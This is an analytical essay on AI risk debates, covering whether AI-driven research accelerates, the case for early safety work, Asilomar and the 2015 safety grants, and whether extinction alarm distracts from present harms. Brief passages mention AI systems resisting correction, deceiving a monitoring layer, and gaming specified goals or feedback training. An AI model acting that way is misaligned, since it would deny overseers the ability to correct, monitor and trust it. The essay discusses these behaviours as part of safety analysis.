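Whether AI progress would accelerate once AI does the research depends largely on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose it takes a year to double AI's research ability, and that AI then does research twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and any number of doublings fits into four years. Physical limits would stop the process somewhere, but perhaps only after enormous gains. If each doubling needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research.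 The real multiple could be above or below two, the point at which every doubling takes the same time. Littman's points about complexity are most useful here, because they give a reason to think that good ideas get harder to find.

This calculation also assumes that AI does all the work. If it did half of the research instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would only go twice as fast. If it did 90%, research would go ten times as fast. The last few tasks that AI can't do would therefore greatly limit the speedup, and OpenAI's figures show that AI lags far behind on some kinds of work compared with others. Experiments also take time on expensive chips, however clever the researcher is. According to Kaplan, most recent gains came from better algorithms. AI could improve these without waiting for new factories, but finding them takes a lot of computing power.

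The leaders of AI companies talk as though very capable systems are close. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes, and to put safeguards in place before each increase. Others think that even very good AI will change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because people and organisations take time to change how they work. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which can use its own models for research as soon as it finishes training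 them.

People who follow the evidence closely have not settled whether the alarm is premature. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours concludes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the main disputes between those who expect AGI soon and those who don't remain unresolved, because nobody has clear evidence either way. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper by the research organisation RAND that recommends the United States keep its options open because so much about the next phase is unknown. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that if trends continue, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, and added, "We also might not." The range of possible outcomes is wide, but something that might happen within a year isn't far off.

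## The case for attending to a risk early

Even if advanced AI were certain to be decades away, it might be sensible to work on its dangers now. That depends on how long safeguards take to develop and whether people could recover from starting too late.

The best-known warnings about advanced AI did not assume that it would arrive soon. In MIT Technology Review, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell quote Nick Bostrom as saying that it is "no part of the argument" of his book that a breakthrough is close. They add that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky also pointed to the risks, and that as far as they know, none of the four called superintelligence imminent. Dafoe and Russell support the case for starting early with comparisons to climate change, nuclear reactors and the discovery of the chain reaction.

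### Climate change, reactors and the chain reaction

Climate change shows that a distant danger can deserve action now, which is all Dafoe and Russell needed to show against Etzioni's survey. But AI differs from climate change in important ways. Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet centuries from now, so every year of delay adds to the damage, while an image classifier built in 2016 did no such lasting harm. Climate scientists also had a measured trend and knew the main remedy, burning less coal, oil and gas, whereas in 2016 nobody knew the remedy for a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal.

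Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car crashes. Dafoe and Russell call this argument nonsense. They rightly point out that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns haven't forgotten that reactors make electricity, and that the hope of cheap electricity is no reason to stop studying meltdowns. But nuclear engineers can use a reactor's design to work out which pump failures would let the core overheat, and nobody had a design for a superintelligence. The comparison shows that people can study a danger without being hostile to the technology, but it doesn't show that they will learn anything useful.

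Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, which shows that a breakthrough can come with almost no notice. What Szilard did next is more instructive, because he could hardly have paid attention any earlier, yet it gave him very little control over what happened. He soon saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and he spent years on the wrong ones before other scientists discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938. In 1939, afraid that Germany would get the bomb first, he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support the research, and six years later the United States bombed Hiroshima.

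### An example with numbers

Without the comparisons, the argument for early attention has three premises:

1. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.
2. Safeguards take years to develop, and a rush of money at the end can't fully make up for a late start.
3. If the AI arrives before the safeguards, the loss may be irreversible.

Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to develop, so people will have it in ten years if they start now and in 20 if they wait a decade. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that advanced AI arrives in the first ten years, a 15% chance that it arrives in the second ten, and an 80% chance that it arrives later or never. Starting now makes a difference only in the 15% of cases where it arrives in the second decade. If it arrives earlier, the safeguard won't be ready, and if it arrives later, the safeguard will be ready either way.

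Now suppose that advanced AI without the safeguard has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that the safeguard cuts this to 5%. Starting now lowers the chance of extinction by 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, or 0.75%. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 60 million lives saved. If the early start costs an extra $1 billion, that is about $17 per life, compared with roughly $5,000 for charities that hand out mosquito nets. So the early start is a bargain, even though it has an 85% chance of making no difference.

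If the figures are bad enough, an early start is no longer the better buy. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion of mosquito nets would save 200,000 people. If the chance of AI arriving in the second decade is only 1%, the early start saves an expected 4 million lives and is still the better buy. But if research done so early also has only a 1 in 50 chance of producing a safeguard that works, because the researchers are studying the wrong kind of machine, the expected saving falls to 80,000 lives and mosquito nets are the better buy.

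Changing the date alone would reverse the answer only if the chance of AI arriving in the second decade were below 1 in 2,000. Critics mostly argue about the date, but they would have a better case if they argued that early research is useless.

After most accidents, people can repair the damage and write better rules, so it is often cheaper to wait and see what goes wrong. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls this approach "wait and learn" and contrasts it with "act, then learn", which suits losses that nobody can undo. He compares an early precaution to a financial option. An investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today, so as to be able to mine it if the cost falls. Similarly, people may never need early safety research, but if they put it off and then need it, they can't recover the lost years.

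### Whether early research is any use

The philosopher Toby Ord took the risk from AI seriously but doubted that specific research on it was worth much yet. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, he argued that people foresee the future less clearly the further off it is. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might find that another part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

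Ord thought that recruiting people and choosing a direction, by contrast, could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He also allowed that some research has to go through a long series of stages, each depending on the last, so hiring more people at the end doesn't help much. The second premise depends on this effect, but it was the one he was least sure of.

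*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) tries to quantify a related choice, between work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years and work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that. Its first model multiplies three ratios: how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival, how well aimed today's work is in each case, and how much work the late problem will eventually receive compared with the early one. The last ratio matters because of diminishing returns. If each doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success, one more researcher in a field of ten contributes about 100 times as much as one more in a field of a thousand.

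Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so preparing for early arrival was about three times as valuable as preparing for late arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so that effort grows exponentially. It replaces the last two ratios with the ratio of work already done on each problem, for which the median guess was 3. The product is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so preparing for late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

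Only five to eight people guessed each ratio, and their guesses differed enormously. Using the lowest guess for every ratio in the first model makes work on late arrival about eight times as valuable as work on early arrival, while using the highest makes work on early arrival about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt was rightly hesitant to take the results at face value. But the reasoning behind the first model doesn't depend on these guesses. If AI arrives in 2030, only people who start work before then can help prepare for it, whereas many more people will have time to prepare if it arrives in 2060.

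### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators face a similar problem of timing, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Evgeny Morozov gives a short version in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes Collingridge's full statement.

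Cars are a good example. In 1900 a city could have kept them out of its centre with a single by-law, but few people foresaw the smog, the traffic jams and the road deaths. By 1960 everyone could see these harms, but millions of people lived in suburbs where they had to drive to buy groceries.

Both sides of the dispute about AI can use the dilemma, because it is an argument against waiting for certainty and also against writing detailed rules early. In 2015 few businesses depended on AI, so governments could have steered it easily, but a law written then would probably have regulated the wrong things. For example, it might have covered robots at length and left out chatbots. In 2026 legislators know far more about what they are regulating, but a strict law would cost far more companies money.

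AI might also make the second half of the dilemma worse. Cars became hard to control because people had come to depend on them. A very capable AI system with the wrong goal might also resist correction, since its operators would otherwise change the goal.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology under control. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping multiple technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Companies now build AI in nearly the opposite way. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the assumptions behind the dilemma, including those about what people can know and who has the power to act. For AI, the assumption about knowledge is the easiest to doubt. Although people in 2015 couldn't foresee everything,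 Russell and colleagues did foresee that machines would game badly specified goals, as they now do.

### Precautions and their risks

Environmental law has long dealt with harms that nobody can prove in time to prevent them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely.

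In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle don't work because precautions carry risks too. A rule against taking any serious risk forbids both regulation and the lack of it, so Sunstein calls it "literally paralyzing". For example, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear reactors to avoid a meltdown, and its power companies burned more coal instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A ban on advanced AI might also lead to deaths, such as by delaying new medicines.

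In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) nevertheless defends a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, which is nearly the reverse of the probability neglect he had described earlier. Second, politicians delay precautions that cost money now and pay off long after they have left office. Third, nobody can give the odds for some dangers.

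One way to choose a policy when the odds are unknown is maximin, which picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits this approach. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, a later article by Sunstein, is more guarded and describes the rule as tempting. A family that followed maximin would never get into a car, because the trip could kill them. A government that faced twenty possible catastrophes with unknown odds could spend its whole budget on the first. The rule also can't decide between developing AI and forgoing it if both could end in extinction, as they could if AI might kill everyone but might also stop a pandemic that would.

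Maximin is most reasonable when a precaution requires giving up little compared with the harm it might prevent. Safety research easily meets this condition, since the most likely bad outcome is wasted money. Halting AI development would mean giving up much larger benefits, so justifying it requires much better evidence that the danger is real.

### Dietterich and Horvitz's middle position

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Thomas Dietterich took a middle position in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in October 2015. They urged computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk is "very small and far in the future". They doubted the intelligence explosion for much the same reason as Littman, but thought machines redesigning themselves might still make big jumps in ability. They also pointed out that a system needn't be especially intelligent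 to be dangerous if somebody puts it in charge of weapons or a large part of the financial markets.

Dietterich and Horvitz thought five nearer-term problems mattered more. These were bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, handovers between machine and person, and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, for example, might drive at 125 miles an hour. Air accidents have happened partly because pilots took over from the autopilot without understanding what the plane was doing.

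This position has aged well, partly because the near and distant problems overlap. Dietterich and Horvitz note that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the car that obeys too literally. They suggested that a second layer of software should monitor an AI system and intervene if it departs from its designers' intentions. Such monitoring is useful for a delivery robot today and might be useful for a superintelligence, though it could fail on a machine clever enough to deceive the monitor.

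However, the problem that deserves most of the effort isn't always the best place to add more. A company whose cars crash loses customers and lawsuits, so it has good reasons to fix its bugs. In 2015, no company was losing customers because a machine might escape control in 2045. If a thousand people work on bugs and ten on loss of control, one more person may well do more good working on loss of control, even if bugs are the bigger problem. Dietterich and Horvitz could accept this, since they wanted more work on both.

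### The Asilomar conference

In a well-known case from the 1970s, biologists acted on a danger before it had hurt anyone. Early in the decade they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

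In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The American government issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

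Asilomar shows that early caution needn't end a technology, but not that it prevents disasters, because there may have been no disaster to prevent. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 appeal but soon came to think the pause was a mistake. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was starting a secret weapons programme that would use the new methods.

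Asilomar was also early in a different sense from the 2015 letter on AI. The biologists already had the technique and knew which experiments worried them, so they were perhaps a year or two ahead of the danger. Most of them depended on government grants, which gave the guidelines force, whereas the leading AI companies have private money and strong rivals. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar that produced a list of principles for AI. One of them, quoted in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), calls for AI's risks to receive planning "commensurate with their expected impact". Few people would disagree with that, but unlike the biologists' guidelines, it doesn't specify which experiments to stop.

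### What the 2015 research money achieved

The research that followed the 2015 letter is a more direct test of early attention to AI. According to Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 teams in July 2015 and planned to give them about $7 million. Most of the money came from Musk, and about $1.2 million came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder. Max Tegmark told Malay Mail (2015) that all previous investment had gone into making AI more intelligent, and that this was the first investment in managing it. He exaggerated slightly, since a few small institutes had worked on the problem for years, but the program was the first grant competition of its kind.

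The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes a wide range of projects. One group planned toy models of machines that let their programmers correct them. Its members compared themselves to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the mathematics of rockets in 1903, long before anyone could build one that reached space. Another project was to study how machines could trust modified versions of themselves, using formal proofs. AI Impacts, which later ran the survey on the odds of extinction, got money to study when human-level AI might arrive.

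Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that the biggest risk was that the research would not be useful. It also noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and suggested that small budgets had put off some strong applicants. Deep learning now underlies all the leading AI systems. This was the nearsightedness Ord had warned about, and it happened even though the field's most important technique was already well known.

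In April 2017 Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. The programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the researchers had organised or attended 87 workshops, though these counts are weak evidence of whether anyone is safer. Four projects seemed especially likely to help the field grow. The average project had only about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety research.

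The most important result may have come indirectly, through the people involved. Paul Christiano led one of the projects. In 2017, by then at OpenAI, he and colleagues published their method of training AI on human feedback, and used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. One of his co-authors was Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy assess the 2015 proposals. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions, and the method also made AI much easier to sell. Little of the credit belongs to the grant, since OpenAI and DeepMind employed the researchers. But the case suggests that early work on control can produce methods that work on real systems, although Christiano now warns that models learn to game this kind of training.

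The record mostly fits Ord's prediction. The programme brought people and some respectability to the field, and nobody has yet developed a reliable way to control a superintelligence. Seven million dollars was very little money, so the programme's failure to solve the problem is weak evidence that early research can't.

### The laboratories that the warnings helped to found

Some critics argue that early attention to the risk backfired because people who feared advanced AI founded the companies now racing to build it.

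There is good evidence that worry about AI's risks helped start some of the companies now developing it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, largely because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, had probably done more than anyone else to speed up its development. By Altman's account, Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

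Altman's remark was partly a provocation, but the reasoning behind it is the same as Szilard's. Someone sees a dangerous technology coming, decides that nobody can stop it, and concludes that the right people should build it first. If several groups reason this way at once, they race to build it.

It is harder to say how much difference the warnings made. Google was already investing heavily in AI, and its researchers were working on translation when they invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Somebody would probably have built large language models without OpenAI, but they might have arrived a few years later, and a few years matter a great deal if safeguards take ten. Some of the companies' founders would answer that their laboratories also employ many of the world's safety researchers. They do, but this makes up for the lost time only if those researchers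 get further than they would have in a slower race. There is no way to test what would have happened without the warnings, so the charge that they sped up AI development is plausible but unproved.

### Early research and early alarm

The argument from lead time supports early research much more directly than early public alarm. A few hundred specialists can study how to control a machine without frightening anyone else. The argument justifies public alarm only if public worry will lead to safeguards that specialists can't bring about themselves, and if the benefits will outweigh the harm the fear does.

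In 2015 the first of these was doubtful. Most of the research money came from one rich man, who had attended the conference in Puerto Rico, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The researchers had to persuade him, not the public, and they found some of the publicity a nuisance. The Kurzweil Library's *Future of Life Institute awards $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks* (2015) reports that when the Future of Life Institute announced its grants, Tegmark complained that the new film *Terminator Genisys* would distract from the real issues. But the institute's own announcement began with the worries of Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, so it was happy to use some alarm to draw attention to the research.

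Early alarm also carries risks that early research mostly avoids. Open Philanthropy worried in 2015 that more attention to the field might bring counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grants to reduce that risk on balance. Cotton-Barratt warned that if people working on early arrival seem confident that AI is coming soon and it doesn't come, they will look silly, and others may then ignore warnings about later arrival. If something has a 5% chance of happening and doesn't happen, researchers who prepared for it haven't misled anyone, but a public warning that left out the probability has.

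Still, some safeguards need public support, because researchers can't pass laws. Legislation can also take years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the act didn't come into force until August 2024, and many of its duties were due to start later. If voters begin to care only once the danger is obvious, legislators may need another three years or more, which is a reason to inform the public several years before a danger arrives. This was a weak reason for alarm in 2015, when few people expected advanced AI within a decade and there was no bill to support, but it is much stronger if superintelligence might arrive in the next few years.

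## Whether alarm about advanced AI distracts from present harms

Public alarm might help get good laws passed and still do harm if it draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms.

The claim that alarm about advanced AI distracts from present harms is about cause and effect. It would be true of newspapers, for example, if they wrote less about biased hiring software because they write about extinction. If they write a lot about extinction and too little about the software for unrelated reasons, these are two separate problems, and solving one wouldn't help with the other.

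Critics also rarely specify whose attention they mean. Alarm could displace four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Individual concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. An experiment can test this.
- News coverage: editors run stories about extinction in place of stories about present harms. Testing this takes counts of articles over time.
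- Research money: funders move grants from one subject to the other. Their grant records would show it.
- Lawmaking: legislators spend their time on superintelligence and neglect fraud or child safety. The laws they pass are evidence, though nobody knows what they would have passed otherwise.

Voters might worry about deepfakes as much as ever while the only committee that handles AI spends a whole autumn on superintelligence. So a result about one of the four doesn't establish what is true of the other three.

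### Why critics think alarm is a distraction

The best-known statement of the hypothesis came three days after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender and colleagues on the harms of language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they accused the letter of steering people towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from three harms already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining more power.

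Gebru and colleagues also argued that describing software as a powerful mind leads people to trust what ChatGPT tells them, and to blame the machine for harms that its makers should answer for. This objection would hold even if alarm about advanced AI drew no attention away from present harms. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

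Gebru and colleagues' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong. The letter asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, and it called for liability for harm caused by AI. Gebru and colleagues also agreed with its proposal for watermarks on synthetic media. But they were right about its main demand, because a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have done nothing about harms from GPT-4 itself.

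That June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that talk of doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities are left out. Both claims may be true, but neither is evidence that attention to present harms had fallen. The same month, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, which included a ban on live facial recognition in public places.

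*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, objects to its dismissal of existential risk. The title refers to the principle that the bigger a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. On this view, Nature couldn't decide how much attention extinction should get without first discussing how likely it is, and that seems right.

The business professor Ethan Mollick made a more careful version of the argument in a November 2026 interview, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). Mollick thinks people obviously should worry about the apocalypse, but he fears that if all the panic about AI becomes panic about extinction, nobody will be able to talk about anything else, such as how to get companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. AI is damaging schools but could also become a universal tutor, and he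 thinks people still have choices to make about which they get. Like *Nature*, he complained about who gets heard, and he was shocked at how rarely workers and managers appear in coverage of AI.

Others suspect that the distraction is deliberate. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. But an executive might talk about extinction to draw attention away from data centers and still fail. Local opposition to data centers grew quickly in the Annenberg surveys of 2026, although that was before September's warnings.

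*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. On this account, critics think talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, among other effects, and that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment did boom, but the paper suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Hype might also make people look harder at a technology's faults. These are good objections, but they only show that the critics haven't proved their case.

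### What happened when people read about extinction

The best direct test so far measured individual concern. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

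Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, with one group reading about existential risks, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that any difference between groups would come from the subject and not the writing.

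Participants then judged existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was how probable they thought it was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it happened.

Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have been alike on average before reading. If reading about extinction displaces concern about present harms, people who read about extinction should give those harms lower ratings than people who read nothing.

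The headlines did frighten people a little. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
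| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six effects go against the distraction hypothesis, though most are small enough to be chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in February was clearly significant.

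The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. As the distraction hypothesis predicts, participants in May who had read about extinction thought present harms mattered less. The June experiment instead found a small rise, with an implied 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so it is unlikely to have missed a fall as large as May's. A simple average of the two results is slightly negative, at about −0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large effect on concern, but they do not rule out a very small one.

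Participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones in every group, including the group that had just read about extinction. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about the same. Either they didn't think of existential risk as everybody dying, or a ten-point scale can't capture the difference between that and many people losing their jobs.

Ratings like these might not show displacement because they don't force anyone to choose. A person can give job losses a nine both before and after reading about extinction, and then give all their spare money to a campaign against extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks and asked about signing a petition, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

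The other limitation is that the comparison group had read nothing. A front-page story about extinction may replace one about bias, and readers then miss what that story would have taught them. Measuring this loss would require comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms. A comparison with people who read nothing measures only whether reading about extinction itself reduces other worries.

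An experiment that lasts a few minutes also can't show what months of coverage do, and its participants weren't deciding what a parliament would debate. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" draw attention away from present ones.

The June experiment was a replication by the same researchers, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still calls the matter contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple, individual-level version of the hypothesis, but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also mentions the opposing view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance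 agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have spent decades studying a more general version of the hypothesis, called the "finite pool of worry". It proposes that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Researchers have mostly applied the idea to climate change. After the 2008 recession, Lorraine Whitmarsh and Elke Weber each reported that economic trouble had displaced concern about the climate.

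The pandemic was a much harder test because it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth measure asked how serious it was for them and their families, and the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

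People talked about climate change less than half as much during the pandemic, though they worried about it almost as much as before. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from Britain, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. They propose a finite pool of attention rather than worry. Two of the researchers whose earlier results had supported the finite pool of worry helped find evidence against it, Whitmarsh in the British study and Weber in this one.

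*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), however, analysed nearly 24 million tweets about the climate and found less fear and anxiety in them when COVID-19 surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and then weakened. But people choose what to tweet publicly, and they may write less anxiously about the climate during a pandemic without becoming less anxious about it. Surveys ask people about their worry directly. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's worries, calls the evidence mixed and mentions research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

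The rival theory, affect generalization, is that worry about one danger spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents the two theories as competing predictions about how a crisis affects other worries. Affect generalization seems more plausible for two dangers from AI than for a virus and the climate, because someone who has just learned that companies can't fully control their models has a new reason not to trust a chatbot with a child. The rise of 0.18 in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment is consistent with affect generalization, although the smaller rise in June wasn't clearly different from zero.

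For institutions, the similarity could have the opposite effect. A newspaper may have only one reporter covering AI, and a parliament only one committee, so two AI issues compete for attention in a way that an AI issue and a climate issue don't. Governments can also put off one problem to deal with another even if the public worries about both. According to *Unveiling the global nexus*, the pandemic delayed climate policies. The climate research therefore gives critics of the alarm little reason to worry that it distracts the public, but more reason to worry that it distracts editors and legislators.

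### Counts of news stories

If extinction has taken over the news about AI, it hadn't done so by late 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 that reported harms or risks from AI, and one article could count towards several categories:

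| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Economic risks alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risks. That is reassuring about jobs, Mollick's main worry. Lennard's complaint about data centers looks stronger by this measure, since existential risk got almost four times as much coverage as environmental harm. But environmental harm might have got just as little coverage even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

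The count has several weaknesses. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. They used the language model GPT-4o to sort the harms, and in a test sample they judged about 15% of its labels to be plainly wrong. The figures are also averages over almost three years, so they might not show a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated the coverage. To test whether extinction stories displaced stories about discrimination, one would have to check whether the latter became rarer in those weeks.

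*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses different categories. The category for over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human autonomy received the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles. This gap matters because teenagers' unsafe use of chatbots later became the subject of some of the most serious lawsuits against AI companies. In the American coverage, right-leaning outlets that wrote about AI safety concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Coverage of extinction and coverage of present harms may therefore have partly different audiences, in which case one would draw fewer readers away from the other.

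*Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading American dailies, found that their coverage emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. A more recent count, OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), divides reports of incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. The share of coverage grew for some themes and shrank for others. Because shares add up to 100%, a theme can lose share even as its coverage grows, as could happen to privacy if stories about it doubled while stories about deepfakes tripled.

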